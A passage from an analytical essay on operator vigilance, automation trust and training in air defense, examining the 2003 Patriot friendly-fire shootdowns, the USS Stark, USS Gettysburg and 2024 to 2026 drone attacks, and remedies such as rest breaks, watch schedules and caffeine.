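An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch, because it believed there was enough evidence by then to do so. Hawley considered this hindsight bias and thought the reprimand was unwarranted.

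The crews had seen false missiles before. While Riggs's team was in Kuwait, soldiers in the battalion's operations center were concentrating on an apparent ballistic missile when a contractor burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. False tracks kept appearing. One officer reported them to headquarters every day, but nobody could explain them. A battery in Jordan had seen the same problem before the invasion, but the Army did not tell the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

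### A general's question

In the spring of 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss in Texas, sent an email that was forwarded several times before it reached Hawley. "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" Vane asked. "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's director asked what it was about. Hawley replied that the Army had shot down a couple of aircraft it should not have, and that he was not surprised.

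The Army Research Laboratory's team spent that summer and fall reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train. They ran no experiment and did not measure anyone's attention. Vane wanted to know how air defense had reached a point where the incidents were almost inevitable, not to have the incidents themselves analyzed again. The team briefed him in October.

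Their explanation starts with designers who automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, without establishing what that would be or whether people could do it. The job gradually changed from operating the weapon to supervising a computer that operated it, but training and procedures had not kept up. In their 2005 report, Hawley and colleagues argued that supervising the computer is a different kind of work, which requires understanding how it reaches its conclusions.

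Crews learned from the Army's culture to trust the system without question, and users kept believing that it would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Vane had complained of an "absolute trust in automation". The team agreed that this misplaced trust was the crews' error, but put most of the blame on decisions that engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

Training made the trust harder to correct. The Army's board of inquiry criticized "rote drills" that left little room for judgment, and concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews whose training had met only a limited standard. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) found that instructors taught the air battle much as they taught equipment setup. A trainee could pass every task in the sequence and still not understand the battle. *Developing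 Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports that crews entered service after a certification called Table VIII, which interviewees described as a "learners permit". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the key crew positions.

The two training reports cite psychologist Donald Norman's rule of thumb that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert at any complex activity. This general estimate was not derived from Patriot crews, so it is better evidence that a short course is inadequate than of how long the course should be.

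The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached compatible conclusions in a separate review. It found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, that air defense units shared too little information, and that Patriot's largely automatic operation was better suited to heavy missile attacks than to this war, in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties and only nine ballistic missiles came in.

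Those numbers help explain how a system can seem both very reliable and very unreliable. Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but two mistakes in eleven engagements is 18%. The second kind of figure is the relevant one for a crew looking at a missile symbol. If the computer mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false missile symbols in the whole campaign. With nine real missiles, nearly a third of the symbols would be false.

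It is difficult to blame trust and training because the crews who shot down nine real missiles also reacted quickly and believed the computer, and those habits worked for them. The Army's team did not compare crews who made mistakes with crews who avoided them, so the study cannot show how much training crews to be more skeptical would have helped, or how many real missiles skeptical crews would have let through.

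Riggs's report contains something close to such a comparison. About 100 miles south of Echo Battery, Alpha Battery's display showed the other F/A-18 in White's flight as a ballistic missile, and the crew had orders to launch. Because they were further back, they had more time, and the officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. The next day, Echo's display showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The crew had lost contact with the battalion and had authority to shoot, but held their fire because they no longer trusted the system. These accounts, which come from unnamed sources, suggest that crews with the same training could catch the machine's mistake if they had time to check or a reason to doubt it.

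### What the Army changed

The Air Force made the first change after the F/A-18 was lost, withdrawing Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defense. The units then needed specific permission for each shot, and getting it often takes longer than a ballistic missile allows. No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody found out what harm this restriction might have done. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

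In October 2004, the Army's team recommended developing more expert crews and redesigning the operators' role so that soldiers, not the computer, actually made the firing decisions. The Army then planned a Fire Coordination Center at battalion level, modeled on the combat information center of a Navy cruiser. The center would take over firing decisions from the existing posts, because the Army believed that two people in a van could no longer manage them alone.

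The Army put the center and new software through an operational test in 2006. Crews completed their training events without reaching the required standard. Under conditions like those of 2003, they shot down simulated friendly aircraft, and Hawley described these shootdowns as "all-too-frequent". The request to release the software to units still mostly left out the problems with crews and training.

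By 2017 Hawley saw some improvements. He thought the most important was that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong. The Army had added oversight to the chain of decisions that leads to a shot. Training included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors showed trainees how to question the computer's classification.

Other things had hardly moved. Courses were not much longer, and most of the changes were additions to the old curriculum. The Army's personnel system still transferred people before they had become proficient. In tests of new software, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when events departed from the script and crews met a situation they had not trained for. (Whether the proposed training would have prevented them is a separate matter, and the evidence on remedies comes later.)

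### "Positive human control"

Hawley's sharpest criticism was of the official policy that automated air defenses had to operate under "positive human control". He wrote that nobody had ever clearly defined this requirement and that it had little effect on how the Army developed or used the systems. Officials would say that a system met the requirement when all it had was "a warm body" at the console. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one.

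Hawley and colleagues had given their own definition of positive human control in 2006, under which decisions to shoot or not to shoot come from conscious problem solving and discernment, not from uncritical acceptance of the computer's recommendation.

This definition requires more than having somebody in the seat, but it is hard to apply. The crew that shot down the Tornado received a warning, interrogated the track, checked it against the rules and decided to fire. An inspector might well call that conscious problem solving, but Hawley might call it acquiescence, because the criteria they checked were the same ones that had caused the computer's error. The definition depends on what the operators were thinking, which an inspector cannot see. A requirement would be easier to enforce if it named actions, such as looking up a track's speed or consulting a source that the computer had not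 used.

It also sets no minimum time for a crew to decide. With less than ten seconds, even an expert operator can exercise very little judgment. Hawley had come to doubt that anyone could train people adequately for this work, and called reliable supervision of a complex automated system in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation".

### Time on watch in the two shootdowns

None of the published documents, including the Defense Science Board's summary and the Army Research Laboratory's reports, gives the length of either crew's watch or how long the crew had been on duty when it fired. The British summary does not list fatigue or time on watch among its eight factors, but the inquiry considered and discounted others that the summary does not name, so it may have examined them. Vane's 23 hours and 59 minutes was a figure of speech. Both shootdowns happened at night, when people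 are more likely to be sleepy, but a sleepy operator may have only just come on duty.

The table sets out what the published accounts contain on each of the possible causes.

| Possible cause | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Decline over the watch | No published record of time on watch | No published record of time on watch |
| Rarity of real targets | No real anti-radiation missile among the eleven engagements | Nine real ballistic missiles in the campaign, and hundreds of false tracks by Riggs's account |
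| Trust in the machine | The Army trained crews to trust the system | Several posts saw the same track, although crews knew that tracks could be false |
| Training | Little practice with false alarms | By Hawley's account, the director did not realize that the order would fire a missile |
| Sensors and identification | Criteria too broad, no IFF reply | Interference, or an aircraft classified as a missile |

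Both crews detected the target in the usual sense, since they saw the symbol and responded before the apparent missile arrived. The crew that shot down the Tornado would have done better to respond later. Neither crew detected the computer's error, and it is not clear that they could have. The first crew had no IFF reply and a poor picture of the surrounding traffic. The second crew had only a few seconds to decide, and several displays agreed with one another.

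If the crew that shot down the Tornado had to authorize the shot, a vigilance decrement would have made them less likely to fire, whether through a stricter criterion or a lapse. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile after deciding to engage, which suggests that they did authorize it. But the Defense Science Board calls the operating procedure "largely automatic", and Hawley implies that batteries were already in automatic mode before the launchers went on standby. If the crew's job was to stop the shot, a lapse could have let it go ahead. Even so, the crew was interrogating the track, so they were not having a lapse at that moment.

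The best argument for a vigilance problem concerns the minutes before the symbol appeared. McCarthy's MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), gives an approximate timeline in which the battery detected the Tornado when it returned to Kuwaiti airspace, but the computer classified it as a missile only when it began to descend. A crew that had been following the track since detection might have known that it was an aircraft. Hawley interprets Vane's "one minute of panic" as a scramble by people who had lost track of the situation and had to work it all out at once.

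This is plausible, and hours of quiet could make it more likely. But the crew had orders to look for ballistic missiles, not to follow aircraft, and without a data link even a fully attentive operator would have known less. McCarthy's timeline gives when the system detected the aircraft, which is not necessarily when anyone looked at it. Showing that the crew lost track of the situation because of time on watch would require evidence that a fresh crew in the same cabin would have kept track of it.

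Boredom explains the second shootdown even less well. According to Riggs, the battalion had dealt with alarming false tracks for weeks, and its crews were on high alert near Karbala, where they expected missiles with chemical warheads. Crews in the Army's 2006 test also made mistaken shootdowns, though they presumably knew that evaluators were watching and that targets would come. Crews therefore seem able to make this kind of mistake without a long, uneventful watch.

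The Army's study took its vigilance findings from outside research. The 2005 report repeats the half-hour limit that Bainbridge had taken from Mackworth, and cites a 1982 book for it. Hawley wrote the first version of the report in 1992, eleven years before the shootdowns. An officer on the Army's investigation later told him that the 1992 version had predicted everything that happened. It had predicted the kind of error well, but it could not be evidence of how long the two crews had been watching in 2003.

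The meaning of "vigilance" also shifted during the project. In the team's diagram of causes, over-reliance on the machine leads to monitoring failures, much as it did in the complacency experiments of the 1990s. The diagram does not include time on watch. Neither of the two recommendations to Vane was to shorten watches or relieve operators more often, which would have been an obvious proposal if the team had found that long watches were wearing out the crews.

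The Army's full inquiry reports are classified and may contain the duty rosters. For the F/A-18 shootdown, a roster showing when each operator sat down might be all that anyone could recover. According to Riggs, none of the electronic data recorders in Echo Battery's battalion was working that night, so there would be no record of what was on the screen.

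## 1987 to 2026: the part the watch played in other air defense failures

The Patriot crews of 2003 reacted quickly to threats that did not exist. A vigilance decrement more often makes watchkeepers report too little, so it is more likely to be found in attacks that got through than in mistaken shots. The exception is when the crew's job is to stop an automated weapon from firing, because a lapse can then allow a mistaken shot. For either kind of failure, it helps to know whether the target was on the display, how long the crew had been watching, what they expected, what information the automation gave them and what investigators blamed.

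### USS Stark and an aircraft the crew knew about

On the evening of May 17, 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The Stark never fired a weapon, and both missiles hit, killing 37 sailors. Iraq was at war with Iran, and its government said the pilot had mistaken the frigate for an Iranian tanker.

The crew had known about the jet for more than an hour. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Captain Glenn Brindel heard of it by 8:05 p.m., when it was about 200 nautical miles away. At 8:55 he asked why there was still no radar picture of it. The watch team in the combat information center, the room where the crew monitors radar and controls weapons, switched the air-search radar to its 80-mile setting and found the jet at 70 miles three minutes later. At 9:02 the team learned that the jet would pass within four nautical miles of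 the ship, and the jet's radar locked on to the ship for several seconds.

MiGFlug's *Nobody Agrees What Attacked the Stark*, a popular account whose times match the Naval Institute's where the two overlap, describes what happened next. At 9:03 the radar operator asked Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, the officer in charge of the watch, for permission to send the standard warning. Moncrief replied, "No, wait." At 9:05 the jet turned toward the ship from 32.5 miles away, and nobody in the combat information center noticed. The jet fired the first missile two minutes later.

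According to the official account quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1987), the crew also mistook the jet's radar signal for one used in searching rather than one used to aim a missile. The Stark sent its first radio warning at 9:09, and at about the same time a lookout on deck reported an incoming missile. The missile struck at about 9:10. (These times follow the Naval Institute's account; the newspaper's are an hour later.) The crew therefore had about five minutes to react after the jet's turn and about three after the launch.

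The missed turn is the event in this case that most resembles a vigilance failure. It mattered a great deal and was visible on the display, but the team assigned to watch did not report it. Unlike an operator who misses a faint echo on an empty screen, however, the team had already detected the jet and failed to recognize that it was attacking. The jet had been on the display for only about seven minutes, and the captain had asked about it ten minutes before it turned.

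Moncrief's reply and the judgment about the radar signal suggest reluctance more than inattention, since in both cases the crew was responding to something it had noticed. If Iraqi jets almost never attacked American ships, the crew could have had a strict criterion before the watch began. The missed turn could have been a lapse, or somebody may have seen the track change and thought nothing of it. Attributing it to time on watch would require knowing when the team came on duty and having some reason to think a fresh team would have noticed the turn.

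Sensors and staffing may also have contributed. Brindel said soon after the attack that the ship's radar had not shown a missile leaving the jet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. That could explain why the team missed the launch, but not why it missed the turn. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, reports that two important weapons stations were empty, one because the sailor on watch had left on personal errands. The ship's second in command was in the room and did not notice. Leaving a station empty has the same effect as a lapse in attention, but giving operators more rest would not fix it.

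Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Attack on the USS Stark* (1987), and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved its findings with modifications that September. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reports that a Navy review recommended courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief, but that the Navy reprimanded them instead and both left the service. The article also reports that the ship had not turned to a position from which its Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun for shooting down missiles, could fire. The Phalanx was designed for the last few seconds of an attack, but to use it the crew had to recognize the danger early enough to turn the ship.

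### Drones that reached bases in Jordan and Kuwait

On January 28, 2024, a drone killed three American troops and wounded dozens at Tower 22, a US base in Jordan. Two anonymous officials gave a preliminary explanation the next day, reported in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024). They said the enemy drone flew in low while an American drone was returning to the base. The defenders may have confused the two, which would explain why nobody tried to shoot the enemy drone down.

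This explanation doesn't establish what the operators saw. They may have seen the enemy drone and misidentified it as the American one, which would not be a lapse of attention. They may have had only one track on the display and assumed it was the drone they were expecting. Or the enemy drone may have been too low to appear, in which case the confusion was only an early guess about why nobody had fired. An attentive crew at the start of a watch could have failed in any of these ways. The account was given one day after the attack, so it is weak evidence for any of them.

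On March 1, 2026, in the opening hours of the US war with Iran, an Iranian drone hit a command center at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. No alarm sounded, and the attack killed six American soldiers and wounded dozens. KTBB's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack* (2026) quotes the Army's finding that the drone "had not been detected by radar or other defensive measures".

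The soldiers' first alarm came at 10 p.m. and their third at 7 a.m. Two and a half hours later they heard the "all clear" and left their bunkers. Some heard an unusual sound for about ten seconds before the drone struck. If radar never detected the drone, nobody at a radar display could have reported it, however alert or well rested. An automatic alarm of the kind Bainbridge wanted would not have helped either if it depended on the same radar.

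The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian drone evaded US detection systems in deadly attack in Kuwait* reports that the Army would not share technical details of how the drone got past the defenses, so it is unclear what "not detected" means. It could mean that the radar received no usable echo, or that it received one and the software discarded it as clutter. In the second case, a person with access to the unfiltered signal might have had a chance to notice the echo, but the sensor and its software would still be mainly at fault, rather than the watch.

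Expectation also played a part at Port Shuaiba, where planners had moved troops because intelligence reports suggested that Iran was unlikely to attack the port. The Army blamed nobody, and according to the Associated Press' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), it concluded that US forces had made every effort to prevent casualties.

### USS Gettysburg and a new watch team

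The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea shortly before 11:30 p.m. GMT on December 21, 2024 (December 22 local time). The two aviators ejected and survived. About a minute later the ship fired at another F/A-18 and narrowly missed. It also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

The cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defense for the strike group of the carrier Harry S. Truman, which had launched strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen that evening. The Houthis had responded sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. A US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* said the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. The cruiser's crew mistook the returning jets for more missiles.

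The Navy released a heavily redacted 152-page investigation a year later. It contains evidence about time on watch, which is rare in these cases. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift took over the combat information center while the jets were returning. The new operators did not know that the ship's IFF system was malfunctioning, and the jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) also mentions the change of shift.

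The operators were therefore near the beginning of their watch, so a decline in vigilance over the watch can hardly explain their error. The handover may have contributed to it. Several crew members told investigators that the IFF system often failed, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, but the operators at the consoles evidently did not know this. Shortening watches to keep operators alert means more handovers, and so more chances to lose such information.

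The fault mattered because it made an unanswered IFF signal weaker evidence of a missile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working system gets a reply from 99% of friendly aircraft and never from a missile. No reply is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If a fault hides half of the friendly replies, no reply is only about twice as likely from a missile. If ten friendly aircraft are approaching for every missile, an operator who believes the system works should put the odds at 10 to 1 that an unanswered track is a missile. An operator who knows about the fault should put them at about 5 to 1 that it is friendly. A careful operator could therefore reach the wrong answer simply by not knowing about the fault.

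Other sources of information were also failing. The Marine Corps Times (2025) reports that Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and a radar plane overhead had problems with its radar. People on the Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. Investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working, as well as distractions on the watch.

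Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) likewise reported that the crew relied too much on the ship's technology. This resembles automation complacency, except that the equipment had repeatedly failed, and the new team trusted it because nobody had told them about the failures.

Some watchkeepers may have recognized the jet. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of this type, reconstructed the event in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, relying on unnamed sources because the Navy had not yet released its findings. By his account, one operator received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted radar coverage. When the radar found the jet again, somebody labeled it a missile. Another operator identified the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button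 to report this, but the message got stuck in the computer. A woman on the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

Eyer's details are unofficial, but they fit the Navy's conclusion that people on watch across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Laboratory studies of vigilance usually test one person pressing one key. On a warship, one person may detect the signal while the team misses it, because the captain has to receive the report and believe it.

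The strike group's battle watch captain, who could have ordered a cease-fire, did not do so for almost five minutes after the first report, even though a voice on the radio had said, "Stop shooting at us." Only a very quick order could have prevented the second launch, which came within about a minute, but the delay left the third aircraft at risk. The people involved had heard that something was wrong and were trying to work out what, so confusion and hesitation explain the delay better than a lapse in attention.

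The evidence on fatigue is weaker than the evidence on the shift change. Business Insider reports that investigators thought crew fatigue may have played a role, and Task & Purpose quotes their view that "physiological and psychological factors" may have reduced the watch team's understanding. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes limited sleep between long shifts across the strike group, not specifically among the Gettysburg's watch team. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), does not mention fatigue in connection with the shootdown. Investigators firmly blamed fatigue for another accident on the deployment, in which tired sailors cut corners on maintaining the carrier's landing gear.

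Tiredness would not be evidence that vigilance declined during the watch, since a sailor can come on duty tired. The captain decided to fire, and the change of shift doesn't show how long he had been on duty.

Investigators called that decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", but they also found fault beyond the captain. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, The Aviationist reports, and a planned ten-day joint exercise had shrunk to two days because of a shortage of supply ships. The cruiser took no part in planning the strikes, and members of its watch team did not understand when the jets would return. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting the ship's type of combat system, including an IFF problem it also found on other ships.

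In an earlier mistake, in February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea fired at a US MQ-9 drone, but the missiles never reached it because the ship's radar system had a technical fault, according to Business Insider. If the early account of Tower 22 is right, defenders there had made the opposite mistake a month before, taking an enemy drone for an American one. Telling every crew to shoot sooner would make a mistake like Tower 22 less likely but a mistake like the German ship's more likely, and telling them to wait longer would do the reverse.

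### From quiet nights to sustained attack

Many air defense crews in the Iran war worked in conditions unlike those of a vigilance experiment, because a crew that had gone months without a real target could suddenly have more targets than it could handle. The Army's report on Port Shuaiba describes hundreds of ballistic missiles and thousands of drones, and calls the campaign the most intense sustained air attack on US forces since the Second World War. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses* describes it as the largest air and missile defense fight in US history.

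Most of the vigilance research applies poorly to such a night. The strictness that operators develop on a quiet watch should weaken or reverse when targets are common. Their attention is less likely to wander, but they have many things to do at once, so complacency becomes the greater worry. Crews also lose sleep. Eleven and a half hours passed between the first alarm at Port Shuaiba and the last "all clear" before the strike, and off-duty air defense crews on bases under attack presumably slept little better than the soldiers there. A half-hour break from the display may restore attention after a dull watch, but it cannot make up for a night without sleep.

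A crew may also keep its wartime cut-off after the raid ends. Suppose operators can tell missiles from friendly jets with a d′ of 3, and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. During a raid in which half of the unidentified tracks are missiles, the best c is 0. After the raid, when 19 friendly jets are returning for every remaining missile, the best β is 19 and the best c is about 1.

| Cut-off after the raid | Share of missiles engaged | Share of friendly jets engaged | Expected number of friendly jets engaged, out of 19 |
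|---|---|---|---|
| The raid's cut-off (c = 0) | 93% | 6.7% | 1.3 |
| The new best cut-off (c = 1) | 70% | 0.7% | 0.1 |

A crew that did not adjust its cut-off after a raid would shoot at about ten times as many friendly jets as one that did. The Gettysburg's crew could have been in this position, because there was some confusion about whether the Houthi attack was over. But a missile that hits a carrier might kill far more people than a mistaken shot at a jet. If missing a missile were 19 times as bad as shooting at a friendly jet, the cut-off used during the raid would still be right afterward, and the crew would need better identification rather than more restraint.

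In March 2026, early in the war, Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three US F-15E fighters, according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026). Kuwait's defenses fought off hundreds of missiles and drones during the war, and a Kuwaiti air defense officer describes the frantic opening of the Iranian attacks in *‘Red Status. Possible incoming’* (Harding, 2026). These circumstances suggest overload, but they do not establish why these particular crews fired. An explanation would have to cover whether the crews authorized the shots or failed to stop them, what their displays showed and how long they had been on duty.

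Later in the war, on December 4, 2026, another American aircraft mistakenly shot down a US F-16 after drone and missile threats near the Strait of Hormuz. Toropin reports that the Pentagon has since replaced the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". The military has not reported that an air defense console was involved, and the investigation is still under way.

By then the war was in its tenth month and large-scale operations had subsided, though Iran was attacking ships more often. Some crews may therefore be back to long waits broken by occasional attacks. That would recreate the conditions for a vigilance decrement, possibly among people already short of sleep.

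### Which failures fit a decrement

The accounts differ a great deal in how much they reveal about the watch.

| Case | Target on the display? | Time on watch | What the crew or planners expected | What the automation indicated | Who or what investigators blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark | The jet, but apparently not the missiles | Unclear | Probably a harmless flight | The jet's radar had locked on | The captain and the officer in charge of the watch |
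| Tower 22 | Unclear | Unclear | A returning US drone | Unclear | Preliminary account only |
| USS Gettysburg | Yes, as an unknown contact | Operators had recently changed over | Missiles, with friendly jets already back | No friendly identification | The captain, training, teamwork and equipment |
| Port Shuaiba | No | Could not have mattered | An unlikely target for Iran | No alarm | Nobody |

The Stark is the only one of these cases that fits a vigilance decrement well, and only because the crew missed the Iraqi jet's turn. Even if everyone present had been watching closely, reluctance to treat the jet as hostile and empty weapons stations would explain much of the failure. Port Shuaiba does not fit, because there was nothing on the radar to miss. The Gettysburg does not fit either, at least for the console operators. Judging Tower 22 and the three F-15Es would require knowing what the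 air defense crews saw and how long they had been watching.

Investigators usually try to establish who did what, whether it broke the rules and which equipment failed, and they can do that without a duty roster. Recording when each operator sat down, when they last slept and what the previous shift passed on would take little extra work, and would at least rule out a decrement in cases like the Gettysburg.

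An accident late in a watch would not be enough to prove a vigilance decrement. Even if attention never declined and accidents were equally likely at any point in a four-hour watch, seven out of eight would happen after the first half-hour. The RAF's scientists avoided this problem in 1944 by allowing for the lengths of the watches. A modern navy or army could do the same with mistakes and near misses, but it would need the length of every watch, including the thousands on which nothing went wrong.

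## Remedies tried since 1948 and their use at an engagement console

Between January 1961 and June 1962, researchers at Fort Bliss, an Army post, ran 14 experiments on ways to keep watchkeepers alert (Bergum and Lehr, 1963, *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*). About 600 National Guard trainees sat in soundproof booths and watched a ring of 20 red lamps light up in turn, 240 a minute. The signal was a lamp that failed to light. Rest breaks, keeping watch together and supervision by an officer worked best. The researchers also tried feedback, money and false signals, among other things.

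These trainees did not have to wait months for a signal and could not fire a missile by mistake, so a remedy that works in a booth may be useless or dangerous at an engagement console. Its value also depends on whether the operator has to find targets, authorize shots or stop them.

### Shorter watches and breaks

Norman Mackworth's participants recovered after half an hour's rest, but Bergum and Lehr found that ten minutes was enough. Twenty trainees watched for 90 minutes without stopping, and another 20 left their booths for ten minutes after each of the first two half-hours. Detection fell and stayed low in the first group but remained high and almost constant in the second. They got much the same result with six signals an hour as with 24. Six an hour is far more than an air defense crew sees in peacetime, but the result gives some reason to expect breaks to help on a quiet watch.

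Evidence from people at work is less clear. European Union rules limit airport security officers to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening, after which they must rest or change tasks. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) write in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* that the limit did not come from research on X-ray screening and probably derives from vigilance experiments. For four months at an international airport, they let 22 screeners work for up to an hour at a time, while 19 others kept to the usual 20 minutes. At low and average workloads, screeners detected a steady proportion of test threats throughout the hour. When bags came quickly, screeners sped up and missed more as time went on. The researchers suggested considering a limit of 30 or 40 minutes.

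Screeners could stop early if they felt tired, and the average session in the longer group lasted only 35 minutes. The results for the last part of the hour therefore come largely from people who felt able to continue. In an earlier simulation by Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), one group had to work for an hour without a break, and the study found no decline either. But another airport study, by Meuter and Lacherez, found that detection under heavy workloads dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

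A screener also has to decide on every bag, whereas an air defense operator on a quiet night may have nothing to decide for hours. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes simulated sentry duty, which may be a closer comparison. Soldiers became slower to detect pop-up targets over three hours, and the researchers recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less.

Real duty periods are much longer. Deployed Patriot operators typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a time, according to *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019). They presumably do not watch the display the whole time, but changing operators even once an hour would be a big improvement.

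The best length and timing of breaks remain uncertain (*An adjustable wave model for attention restoration*, 2026). One difficulty, according to *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World*, is that vigilance tests produce few responses in a given time, which makes them less reliable than tests that keep people continuously busy. An experimenter would therefore need many participants to tell whether a five-minute break works as well as a ten-minute one.

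### What relief would cost

A seat staffed around the clock in eight-hour shifts needs three operators a day. If two operators alternate on each shift, with 30 minutes on and 30 minutes off, the seat needs six. A Patriot cabin has two seats with displays, so it would need 12 operators a day instead of six.

A shorter rest would require fewer operators. Three could cover both seats if each worked for 30 minutes and rested for 15, with one operator replaced every 15 minutes. At each change, the person in the other seat would already have been watching for 15 minutes, so the crew would be less likely to lose information than if a whole new team took over, as on the USS Gettysburg. However, all three operators would have to be qualified for both seats.

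Leave, sickness and training increase the numbers further. The table assumes that each operator is available on 70% of days.

| Schedule for a two-seat cabin | Operators needed each day | Operators needed on the roster | Cabins that 90 operators could staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour shifts without relief | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 30 minutes on, 15 off | 9 | 13 | 6 |
| 30 minutes on, 30 off | 12 | 18 | 5 |

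A force with a fixed number of operators would therefore have to close four or five of its ten cabins to give everyone regular relief. It could train more people, but they would take years to become experts. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army already moved Patriot operators to other jobs before they became proficient. If a force doubled its operators quickly, many would be novices, and a rested novice may be worse than a tired expert at recognizing the machine's mistakes.

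Resting operators could do other work in the battery, which would reduce the working time lost to relief. But the Fort Bliss trainees left their booths to rest, so their results do not show whether maintenance or paperwork would restore attention as well as rest does. A commander with few operators might reserve half-hour relief for periods when the weapon is in automatic mode, because a lapse in attention can then let a mistaken shot go ahead.

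### Sleep, watch schedules and caffeine

*Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a simulated radar task in which people detected every target after six hours awake but only 70% after 66 hours. Lost sleep does the most harm in the early morning.

Navies can reduce sleep loss by choosing a watch schedule that fits a 24-hour day. A rotation of five hours on and ten off repeats every 15 hours. A sailor who starts one watch at midnight starts the next at 3 p.m., then 6 a.m. and 9 p.m., and must keep changing when to sleep. Three hours on and nine off repeats every 12 hours, so the sailor can sleep at the same time each day. It also shortens each watch, but it needs four teams instead of three.

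In *Towards a Fatigue Management System for the U.S. Navy*, Cordle (2026) blames lasting harm to sailors' health on rotations that ignored the body clock and a culture that took pride in fatigue. Cordle, a retired Navy captain who later worked on human factors, lists several accidents in which investigators identified fatigue as a cause. They include the 2017 collisions of the destroyers Fitzgerald and McCain, which together killed 17 sailors, and the 2025 collision of the carrier Harry S. Truman.

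In the first week of June 2026, more than 130 experts from all the US military services attended the first military summit on sleep and fatigue. The Navy has made its Office of Warfighting Advantage responsible for the problem, which Cordle considers important because nobody had been willing to take charge of it. As of July, the Navy had fatigue policies for most of its major areas of warfare but still no overall program for education, research and policy.

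Cordle has campaigned for these changes, but the US Government Accountability Office and the National Transportation Safety Board have also made recommendations on fatigue to the Navy. The collisions he cites involved ship handling, so they are weak evidence about how operators perform at a radar console. Better sleep would help a crew start each watch rested, but in laboratory experiments even rested people perform worse as a watch goes on.

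Caffeine can help when sleep is impossible. *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined seven trials in sleep-deprived people, nearly all of them men in military service or training. Caffeine improved vigilance and reaction time by about 0.73 standard deviations, a moderate effect. In military tasks such as shooting, it mainly made people faster.

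The seven trials may cover only six experiments, because two of them have the same number of participants, average age and dosing times. *Caffeine improves reaction time, vigilance and logical reasoning during extended periods* (Kamimori, McLellan and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiment that may have been reported twice. In it, 20 Special Forces soldiers stayed awake for three nights and slept for four hours each afternoon. Those given caffeine took four 200 mg doses every 24 hours.

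Caffeine can help rested people too. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a trial in which 200 mg improved detection over two hours in 24 rested young men. But caffeine seems better suited to an occasional night of alarms than to months of routine watches, partly because it can make sleeping afterwards harder. Stronger stimulants, such as the Benzedrine that Mackworth tested, have the same drawback. Faster reactions are also less useful to an operator who authorizes shots, because the most dangerous error in that job is approving a shot too readily.

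### Practice targets and feedback

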